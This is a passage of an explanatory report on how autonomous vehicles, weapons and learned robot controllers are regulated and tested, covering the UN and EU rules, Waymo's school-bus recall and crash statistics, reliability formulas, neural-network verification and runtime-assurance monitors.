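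The UNECE forum voted for global rules on fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The headline of UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) is slightly premature, because governments can still object. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the draft, which will be Regulation 185, on July 30. It becomes binding after six months unless more than one fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, and as of early December 2026 no authority could grant an approval under it.

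A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, serves countries such as the United States that do not use type approval. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for public comment, explains that each participating country is expected to begin adopting some or all of the text into its own rules. A country that decides it cannot must notify the forum in writing and give its reason. The American delegate told the January session that the United States was proud of the work, but that statement does not commit NHTSA to adopting the text. China's delegate described a national regulation that is based on the draft and adds more detailed provisions.

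### The UN method, step by step

Before it examines the car, the authority audits the maker's safety management system, the procedures the company uses to find hazards, decide on software releases and learn from incidents. An auditor might take one real report, say from a test driver who thought the taxi passed a bus too fast, and check who read it, how long that took and whether anyone had the power to hold back the next release.

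The maker then presents a safety case. It might claim, for example, that the taxi will not seriously injure a pedestrian who emerges from behind a stopped bus. It would argue that the taxi always drives slowly enough to stop within the road it can see, and support this with simulations, track results and driving logs. A good reviewer looks for the argument's assumptions. This one assumes that the taxi recognises a bus, so the reviewer would ask what the taxi does beside a removal van or an unusually shaped coach.

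Automated vehicles are generally expected to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets makers choose how to show this and does not favor any one method. One company might compare crash rates, and another might model how quickly a careful driver reacts. This flexibility is convenient for makers, but it will be hard to compare approvals that rely on different models of the benchmark driver.

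The physical tests largely check the maker's evidence. The authority assesses whether the simulation is credible, then has its technical service run a selection of scenarios on a track. The testers might park a bus, pull a dummy out from behind it and vary the taxi's speed and the moment the dummy appears. If the simulation predicted that the taxi would stop with 1.5 metres to spare and it stops with 20 centimetres, the taxi has avoided the dummy but the simulation is wrong. The thousands of other simulated runs that the maker never repeated on a track may be wrong too. The Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems applies the same reasoning when a live flight disagrees with the model.

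On public roads, testers can ride in an automated taxi for days and watch whether it slows beside buses, leaves room for cyclists and obeys a police officer's hand signals. They cannot send a pedestrian out in front of it, but the road test is still the best check on whether it anticipates hazards, because a taxi that slows beside buses does so whether or not a pedestrian is hidden behind them.

After approval, the maker has to monitor its vehicles, store data from them and report certain occurrences to the authority. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes this reporting as part of the same framework as the audit and the safety case. If its taxis brake hard beside buses ten times as often as the safety case predicted, for example, the maker should find out from its own data before somebody is injured.

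Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the approach avoids a single clear-cut measure of performance. This prevents a maker from tuning its car to a short list of known tests, but it requires reviewers to find flaws in an argument written by people who know the system far better than they do. Because approvals carry over between countries under the 1958 agreement, a maker can generally choose where to apply. In January, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to countries that merely receive an approval. The United Kingdom's delegate answered that they apply only to the authorities that grant one. A weak authority in one country could therefore approve a car for use in all the countries that accept its approvals.

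Common guidance would help, and a draft gives advice on confirmatory tests and the structure of a safety case. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). On that schedule, authorities could begin granting approvals about two months before they agree on how to interpret the rules. Some governments wanted to finish the guidance sooner, but others thought changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

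### Europe already has a rule, and Britain is writing principles

The European Union adopted its own rules without waiting for the UN. Since 2022, Regulation 2022/1426 has allowed authorities to approve fully driverless vehicles for three uses: travel within a predefined area, travel along a fixed route between hubs, and automated parking in chosen car parks. Member states still decide where such vehicles may run.

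This regulation is more explicit than Regulation 157 about hidden pedestrians. The vehicle must show "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians and cyclists, whether or not its view of them is obstructed, by driving in a way that reduces risk before the situation becomes critical. The text gives no speed for passing a bus. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, using accident data where they exist and data on careful human drivers, and the authority judges the result.

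Hard braking can also injure passengers. In normal driving, the combined sideways and lengthways acceleration of a shuttle with standing passengers may not exceed 2.4 m/s², about a third of what our taxi used. The shuttle may brake harder in an emergency, and the regulation forbids putting the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside. If a shuttle kills a pedestrian because it braked too gently, its maker therefore can't defend the decision by arguing that it kept passengers from falling.

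The regulation sets two slightly different standards for overall safety. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service, which includes vehicles driven by tired and distracted people. Its rule on acceptance criteria instead refers to vehicles that people drive competently and carefully. An automated vehicle only slightly safer than one with an ordinary driver would not pose an unreasonable risk under the definition, but an authority could reasonably object that it fails the acceptance criteria.

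The EU also limits the number of automated vehicles. The European Commission had planned to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024. In March 2026, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit for automated valet parking, effective March 24, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment of Automated Valet Parking* (2026). Driverless taxis stayed under the EU's small-series limit, which for passenger cars is 1,500 of each type a year.

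Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs type approval, for which the government intends to use the UN regulation, and then a separate authorisation confirming that it can drive itself safely and legally. A regulator will then supervise the vehicle and be able to impose sanctions, and independent investigators will examine incidents. The law firm CMS expects the whole system to be working in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The provisions for taxi- and bus-style passenger services already have legal effect, according to another law firm's summary, Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

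The transport secretary will use a statement of safety principles to decide whether to authorise vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed in September, includes a draft with ten principles. One is that vehicles should predict, detect and respond to hazards "proactively". Our taxi would break this principle if it drove past the bus at 50 km/h. Others cover traffic law, weather, emergency services, predictable behaviour and staying within the limits of the design.

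The standard is again the careful and competent human driver. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that a careful and competent driver is already better than average because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Some people suggested a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but the department declined. British deployments will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results, police collision data are unreliable in some regions, and collision counts only become available after the decision to authorise. These are sound reasons not to make a collision target a condition of entry, but they are weaker reasons not to set one for later, when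 the fleets are larger and the secretary has to report on their performance every year anyway.

Instead of the number, the department relies on the assumption that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. That seems likely for the mistakes people make, but it is less certain for mistakes no careful person would make. The department acknowledges that automated vehicles may bring different risks.

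### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American school buses have long used signals to protect children hidden from other drivers. When a bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and state laws generally require other drivers to stop and wait, whether or not they can see a child.

In September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a Waymo robotaxi that stopped beside a school bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened a defect investigation in October. Waymo said the car had approached from an angle from which it could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. If so, nothing in the car had malfunctioned, so the failure falls under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262.

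The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on its buses, and in November it reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In one case, a pupil had only just crossed in front of the car. Some of the passes came after Waymo told the district it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving and leaving, but the company declined.

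In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past a stopped school bus with its lights flashing or its sign out. The remedy was a software update, which Waymo had finished installing on November 17, more than three weeks before the recall became public. Cameras in Austin continued to record violations after the update. A recall puts the manufacturer's remedy on record and obliges the company to carry it out, but it does not test whether the remedy works. In this case, the school district was in a better position to check than the regulator.

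The federal crash reports would not have revealed the problem either, because the cars hit no one. European rules on data recording might do little better. Regulation 2022/1426 requires driverless vehicles to record events including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, system failures and requests to a remote operator, but a car that misjudges a bus and drives smoothly past it may trigger none of these.

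In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, began its own inquiry. Its preliminary findings include an incident in Austin on January 12, when a robotaxi stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether it was a school bus with its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Because the assistant made the error, a software update alone could not have prevented the incident. European rules count remote assistants as part of the vehicle's safety concept, so an authority there could test them as well as the car, for instance by showing them dozens of recorded buses and counting the wrong answers.

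## How much testing each regime counts as enough

If a European authority did test a remote assistant on recordings of buses, it would have to decide how many to use. If the assistant answered 59 out of 59 correctly, the authority could state with 95% confidence that the assistant is right at least 95% of the time. The same calculation shows how much a few missile launches or a few million miles of driving can prove.

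Let $R$ be the chance that one trial succeeds. If the trials do not affect one another, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $R^n$. An assistant who is right exactly 95% of the time has a 4.8% chance of getting 59 in a row, and a worse assistant has less. A tester who wants confidence $C$ therefore picks $n$ large enough to bring $R^n$ down to $1 - C$:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - C)}{\ln(R)}$$

Showing 95% reliability with 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a failure, while 90% reliability with 90% confidence takes 22. When failures are rare, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

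A single failure makes a reliability test much longer. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), an Army Research Laboratory report, calculates that 95% confidence in 90% reliability takes 29 trials if all succeed and 46 if one fails. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and the report's summary swaps them. It gives 29 trials for 90% confidence in 95% reliability, which takes 45 if all succeed.

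### What a few live shots can prove

Directive 3000.09 sets neither $C$ nor $R$, and few programmes can afford 59 launches of an expensive weapon. Too few test results for autonomous weapons are public to use here, but tests of other recent weapons show the scale of live testing. FlightGlobal reports that the AARGM-ER, a missile that attacks enemy air defences, succeeded in one of three tests against simulated defences in fiscal year 2025. By Collins's method, that result is compatible with a true reliability between about 2% and 86%. The two failures were probably more useful to the engineers than the reliability estimate, because each gave them a fault to trace.

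There can also be too few test launches to support any judgment. The War Zone's *Pentagon Still Unsure About Lethality Of Dark Eagle Hypersonic Missile* reports that the Pentagon's testers did not have enough data to evaluate the weapon's effectiveness or lethality. Commanders who do not know how much damage one missile does may fire several at the same target, and each Dark Eagle battery has only a few missiles.

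In June 2025 the Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 "bunker-buster" bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, testers found that the bombs guided accurately and functioned as intended, then took the weapon off their oversight list. Fourteen successes support a claim of about 81% reliability at 95% confidence. That figure may be too high, because the formula assumes 14 independent trials and all the bombs were dropped in one operation.

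For the loitering munition in the earlier examples, the 16 flights that cover every pair of conditions would support 83% reliability if all of them succeeded. The Army would need about 15,000 flights without an attack on a civilian lorry to show by flying alone that the munition makes such an attack less than once in 5,000 flights. A programme that claims such a low rate is relying mainly on analysis, simulation and engineering judgment.

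### Miles without a death

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to cars. They treated each mile as a trial and each death as a failure. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers did in 2013. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

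Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. The uncertainty in a count of $x$ deaths is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the count, so an estimate within 20% needs 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public used them.

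That conclusion still holds for a new company with a new car. But by the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the 275 million in the RAND calculation. The total does not settle the question of deaths, because the calculation requires 275 million miles without a death, and one death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate statistical test of deaths.

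The national benchmark is also a poor match because it covers every kind of road, while Waymo's published comparisons cover city streets but not freeways. It is also slightly unfair to a small fleet, because when two ordinary cars collide and one person dies, the national rate divides that death by both cars' miles, while a driverless fleet's rate divides it by only its own car's miles.

As human driving gets safer, autonomous vehicles also need more test miles to show they are at least as safe. The national rate for 2025 was 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an early estimate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the distance needed from 275 million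 miles to about 303 million.

RAND's best-known larger figure was five billion miles to show a 20% improvement over human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that this and similar estimates from Mobileye and Volvo used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. It matters most for a fleet much safer than human drivers, because such a fleet has few deaths to count and can prove its advantage sooner. By exact calculation, a fleet with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers would have about an 87% chance of showing that it is safer by the time it had driven 580 million miles. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the start of 2028.

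### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner. Three comparisons are now large enough to be useful, all of them about Waymo, because other American operators do not publish their mileage.

The most independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies must send to the federal regulator and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

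Another study used insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results, which include a separate baseline for people driving the newest cars. The third comparison is Waymo's own. Waymo updates it regularly, using methods from its researchers' peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

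| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of the newest cars | 86% and 90% fewer |
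| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes on streets in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

The gains differ by type of crash. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. It counts 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 for human drivers. The improvement is smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 compared with 169. In most of those 88, someone probably drove into the back of the Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

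The results also differ by city. IIHS's summary of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reports a 76% reduction in crashes in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo crashed 4% more often, though the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but it counted only injury crashes and weighted the human baseline towards the riskier districts where its cars spend their time. It also raised the baseline to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

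A better objection is that a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares federal crash reports from all driverless operators with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of the human ones. Among driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

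Waymo replies that its count includes people outside the car, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is sitting behind them. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the claim that empty seats produce most of the result. Empty seats still have some effect, though, and a robotaxi company that ran fuller cars would probably see somewhat more injuries per mile.

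Jang also warns against using tows as a sign of severity. Only the driverless car needed a tow in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle did in 159, even though the driverless car was usually standing still. Companies send a truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, and a broken sensor is enough to prevent it from doing so.

Teoh and colleagues sorted the reports by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used a language model, which agreed with the coded crash type 74% of the time. But it recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the coded points of contact showed the driverless car striking the other vehicle, apparently because it followed the operators' descriptions.

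The comparisons measure Waymo against all drivers, including drunk and tired ones. The UN and British rules use a careful and competent driver as the standard, but nobody has mileage records for careful drivers alone. Waymo also pools data from all its software versions, because each has too few miles on its own. It uses its safety case to decide whether to release a version and the crash record as a check after release.

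### Hours of driving and hours of robot work

Robot makers measure reliability per hour. At 30 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is

$$1.09 \times 10^{-8} \times 30 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{-7} \text{ deaths per hour}$$

or one death in about three million hours. Performance level d, the usual grade for a robot's protective stop, allows between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour. The road figure falls inside that range, but this does not make a factory robot as deadly as a car.

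A failed stop causes a death only if a worker needs it before anybody finds the fault and the blow is fatal. The light curtain in the earlier example has 2.5 dangerous failures per ten million hours. If a worker is in the way in one of every five failures, and one blow in 50 is fatal, the cell causes one death per billion hours, a rate more than 300 times lower than on the road.

The level d figure leaves out the worker who reaches over a working light curtain, while the road figure includes every cause of death, from speeding to bald tyres. The closest equivalent to level d for a car is the hardware target in ISO 26262, but a car could meet that target and still kill people by wrongly predicting what they will do.

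| Claim, with 95% confidence | Highest acceptable failure rate | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| A missile works in 95% of shots | 1 in 20 shots | 59 shots |
| A driverless fleet kills no more often than US drivers did in 2013 | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles, or 9.2 million hours at 30 mph |
| A protective stop meets level d | 1 dangerous failure in a million hours | 3 million hours |

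An integrator proves that a robot cell meets level d by adding up the failure rates of its relays, sensors and controllers, rather than by running the cell for three million hours (about 340 years). Other factories have used these parts by the thousand, and a relay wears out in much the same way in all of them. A missile programme has no comparable record of use for the whole weapon. Its "failure" usually means a miss or a dud, which is a problem for the mission before it is a danger to bystanders, and a commander would learn nothing useful from the number of misses per hour of flight.

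### When the test conditions are not the conditions of use

Collins's tables apply to identical, independent trials. In 2016 a commentator on the website Driverless Future objected that the RAND argument treats fatal accidents as independent events with a constant rate. The criticism is fair, because the rate changes with each software release and each new city, and the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco shows that miles in one place are weak evidence about another. Cars that run the same software also share its mistakes. If one misreads a stopped school bus from a certain angle, all of them probably will, and a million miles without a bus at that angle won't reveal the mistake.

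Road tests reflect later operating conditions reasonably well. A fleet tested in the city where it will work meets roughly the same mix of weather, traffic and bad drivers that it will meet the following year, and regulators can restrict it to that city.

A weapon's test record is much weaker evidence, because an enemy chooses the conditions. The invented machine described earlier fails once in 1,000 encounters in normal conditions and once in two under a rare glare. If testers fly it 59 times and the glare occurs naturally, in one encounter in 1,000, the machine has a 92% chance of passing every test, and the testers have only a 6% chance of encountering the glare. If it passes all 59, they could correctly calculate 95% reliability at 95% confidence, even though an enemy who exploited the glare could make the machine fail half the time.

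More flights of the same kind wouldn't help much, since the error lies in the mix of conditions. Testers could instead require 59 successes under each combination of conditions. The munition example has 288 combinations of vehicle, weather, light, distance and countermeasure, so this would take 16,992 flights, and the enemy could still invent a countermeasure that wasn't tested.

Testers can also give a skilled team the weapon and a few weeks to find ways to defeat it, as an enemy would. They learn how long the team took and which tricks worked. This is valuable, but no formula converts two weeks without success into a failure rate against a hostile army that has two years. The team also needs equipment that realistically imitates the threat. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Says Top Missile Defense Challenge Is Using Realistic Threat Stand-Ins* reported that the Pentagon's testing office found this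 to be the biggest challenge in missile-defence testing in fiscal year 2022.

### What simulation can repair

Simulation makes rare conditions easier to test. If glare occurs in one of every 1,000 encounters, testers would need about 200,000 encounters to meet it 200 times by chance. In a simulator, they can run 200 encounters with glare and a few thousand without, estimate the failure rate in each condition, and weight each rate by how often the condition occurs in real life. For a weapon, they can skip the weighting and look at the worst condition, because an enemy would pick that one. In both cases, the method only covers conditions that someone thought to simulate.

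Waymo used a version of this for deaths, which are too rare to measure from road driving. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are more informative about deaths than the road record so far, provided the simulated cars and people behave like real ones.

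The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, needs simulation for a similar reason. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it accepts that live trials of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible". It also wants testers to keep checking each simulator by statistically comparing its predictions with physical test results.

Suppose a simulator predicts that the munition succeeds in 95% of attacks, and the Army flies ten real ones. If only seven succeed, the simulator is almost certainly wrong, since a 95% reliable munition would succeed seven times or fewer in only about one in 90 such tests. If all ten succeed, the result fits the prediction, but by Collins's table it is also compatible with a reliability as low as 74%. A few live shots can therefore expose a bad simulator much more easily than they can confirm a good one. Testers learn more from each shot if they compare details such as the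 distance at which the camera first detected the vehicle, as well as hits and misses.

A simulator's errors are more dangerous when they make an unsafe run look safe than when they make a safe run look unsafe. In an invented example, engineers simulate a self-driving car meeting a pedestrian who crosses the road, then restage 100 of the runs on a test track with a real car and a dummy. Of the 50 runs that were unsafe in simulation, 30 are also unsafe on the track, and of the 50 that were safe, 45 are also safe. The 20 false alarms waste only some track time, but the company would have counted the five runs that wrongly looked safe as evidence of safety. If the same one-in-ten error rate held across 10,000 runs that were safe in simulation, about 1,000 would be unsafe in reality.

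A simulator that was once accurate can also become outdated as enemy weapons change. In February 2025, Sherman reported in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding* that the Pentagon's chief tester had found gaps in the simulations used to judge new missile-defence interceptors. The Missile Defense Agency had struggled to update them for more sophisticated missiles, electronic warfare and countermeasures, and was withdrawing money from a modelling project at the time.

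## Testing and retraining controllers learned from data

A flawed simulator does more harm when engineers use it to train the controller as well as test it. Many learned robot controllers, called *policies*, are trained in simulation by trial and error (reinforcement learning). If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the policy learns strides that work only in the simulator, and those strides will score well in tests there.

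### Why ordinary checks fail

An invented example is a four-legged robot that carries parts between machines in a factory. Fifty times a second, its walking policy takes in 48 numbers, such as joint angles, body tilt and the desired speed, and sends a target position to each of twelve motors. The policy is a neural network with two layers of 256 neurons each, which is small by current standards. Its roughly 81,000 internal numbers were learned in simulation, where the robot was rewarded for keeping to the right speed and penalised for falling.

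An engineer who writes a walking program by hand might include a rule that the robot shortens its next step if a foot slips more than two centimetres. A tester can check that rule by making a foot slip three centimetres and measuring the next step. A network trained on data contains no such rule. It may shorten the step, widen the robot's stance or do something no engineer thought of, and any of these could be right, so the tester can check only the overall result, such as whether the robot stays upright on a wet ramp.

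Reading the program doesn't help much either. The code that runs the network is a few dozen lines of multiplication and addition, and it is the same whether the policy walks well or trips over a cable. Software testers also measure coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests have run. A single step of the robot runs every line, so 100% coverage is uninformative. Counting the combinations of active and inactive neurons tested would be more useful, but 512 neurons allow up to $2^{512}$ combinations. Most can never occur, but the rest are too many to test.

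The network also produces an output for every input, even one unlike anything in its training. If someone leaves a plastic sheet on the floor and training never included a surface that slides, the policy still sends twelve motor targets, with no sign that the situation is new. Engineers reduce this problem by randomly varying friction, weight and other conditions during training. *ContractionPPO* (2026) describes four-legged robots that learned to trot, bound and recover from disturbances through this or related methods, but notes that such policies still lack formal guarantees of safety or stability.

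Retraining the policy on wet floors may also change how it climbs stairs, because every input passes through the same 81,000 numbers. With hand-written rules, a programmer can edit the rule about slipping without changing the rules about stairs. If the old version of the policy stays upright on 950 of 1,000 test courses and the new one on 970, the new version might have fixed 35 of the old failures and introduced 15 new ones, perhaps all on stairs. Testers therefore have to compare the two versions course by course.

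### Proving properties of a network

More test courses cannot rule out a failure on an untested course. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry relies on sampling because it works for large systems, but that sampling cannot give a formal guarantee. *Formal verification* can give one by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range.

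A toy function from Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, is enough to show the principle:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) + 3$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $2x$ lies between −2 and 2, and $2x - 1$ lies between −3 and 1. ReLU turns that range into 0 to 1, and adding 3 gives 3 to 4. These steps cover all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1, so they prove, for example, that the output never exceeds 5.

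In a larger network, the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything, because the calculation treats numbers that depend on the same input as unrelated. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) gives an example in which a proof requires that a quantity never be positive. One version of the formula gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, so the proof fails, but an equivalent version gives −5 to 0, and the proof succeeds.

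α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, reduces the error by tracking sloping upper and lower limits, which preserve some of the connection to the input. If the result is still inconclusive, the verifier splits the input range into pieces and checks each one, processing tens of thousands at a time on a graphics chip.

These tools now work well on small problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled all 50 cases in a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The tool proved the property in 34 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 16. The weakest of the five tools settled 19. Four tools got the same results on a benchmark built on a traffic-sign detector, proving 11 cases and finding violations in 28. Violations are useful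 too, because engineers can add those inputs to the training data.

Harapanahalli and colleagues went further by training a controller and proving a property of it at the same time. Their controller has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, with fewer than 3,000 parameters, and steers a simulated quadcopter drone with a ten-variable state. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card. The proof covers speeds of up to 5 metres per second in each direction and tilts of up to 22.5 degrees. Within those limits, a drone that starts off course moves steadily back towards its planned path, and the gap at least halves about every seven seconds under the distance measure used in the proof.

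The guarantee holds only within the proven region, and some simulated flights left it, although the controller brought them back. The proof also assumes that the motors can deliver whatever the controller commands. It covers only staying on a path, so the path itself must avoid obstacles.

Akinwande and colleagues proved a more directly useful property, that a machine reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. For a simplified car with four state variables, their method checked both in about 9 to 13 minutes, compared with 19 to 49 minutes for the best earlier method. For a simplified aircraft with six variables, over only ten time steps, their method was slower, taking three to four hours compared with up to two hours for the earlier method.

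The factory robot has more than 30 state variables, and its motion changes abruptly whenever a foot lands. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes scaling to modern, complex policies as a bottleneck for many verification methods. A proof for such a robot would also cover only a mathematical model, so engineers would still have to test whether the real floor and motors match it.

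### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

In *runtime assurance*, engineers verify a simpler system that monitors the policy and takes over when the machine nears a safety limit, so they do not have to prove anything about the policy itself. The best-known design, Simplex, pairs a high-performance controller with a verified baseline controller, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the baseline controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again. The factory robot's baseline controller, for example, has to slow the robot and lower it to the floor but does not have to deliver a part.

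*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a typical cycle, which the system repeats many times a second:

1. The monitor reads the machine's current state, such as its position and speed.
2. It takes the command that the policy proposes and calculates what state the machine would be in one step later.
3. It applies the switching condition, which is whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that later state.
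4. If the fallback could, the policy's command goes to the motors. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

Suppose the factory robot is walking at 2 metres per second towards the edge of a loading dock. The monitor checks ten times a second. The fallback takes 0.15 seconds to start slowing the robot, then slows it at 2 m/s². The sensor that measures the distance to the edge can be wrong by 10 centimetres. The policy might also speed the robot up before the next check, at up to the motors' limit of 2 m/s².

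| Part of the distance | Speed stays at 2 m/s | Policy speeds up until the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Travel before the next check | 0.20 m | 0.21 m |
| Travel before the robot starts to slow | 0.30 m | 0.33 m |
| Braking | 1.00 m | 1.21 m |
| Sensor error | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 1.60 m | 1.85 m |

The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback when the edge is 1.85 metres away. If the designer assumed a steady speed and chose 1.6 metres, a badly timed burst of speed could carry the robot over the edge.

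These figures depend on the motors, the brakes and the sensor, which engineers can measure, and not on the policy's 81,000 numbers. The US Air Force has used the same idea in its F-16s since 2014. An onboard system predicts the aircraft's path and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls it upright and makes it climb. The system works the same way whether the pilot has fainted or misread an instrument.

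This independence could let engineers retrain a policy without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that the limit on risk can stay the same even if someone replaces the policy with a hostile one while the machine is running. The proof requires a verified fallback and a policy that can reach the motors only through the monitor.

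The monitor must also remain reliable over repeated attempts. Suppose it has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting any one dangerous command. If the policy proposes ten dangerous commands in turn and the robot carries out the first that passes, the chance of an accident is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, assuming that the errors are independent. With 50 attempts it is 92%. Wan and colleagues propose that the monitor issue a list of permitted commands, with a limit on the chance that the list contains *any* dangerous one. The policy can then choose any command on the list.

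### Where runtime assurance breaks down

The 1.85-metre switching distance is based on a dry floor. If the floor is wet and the robot can slow at only 1 m/s², it needs about 3.1 metres to stop, and a robot that switches to its fallback at 1.85 metres could go over the edge at about 1.6 m/s. *Enumeration-Guided Training* gives a formal proof for its fallback, but the proof applies to a neural network's approximation of how the machine moves. The fallback's assumptions therefore need testing in the worst conditions the machine will meet, even if nobody tests the policy in those conditions.

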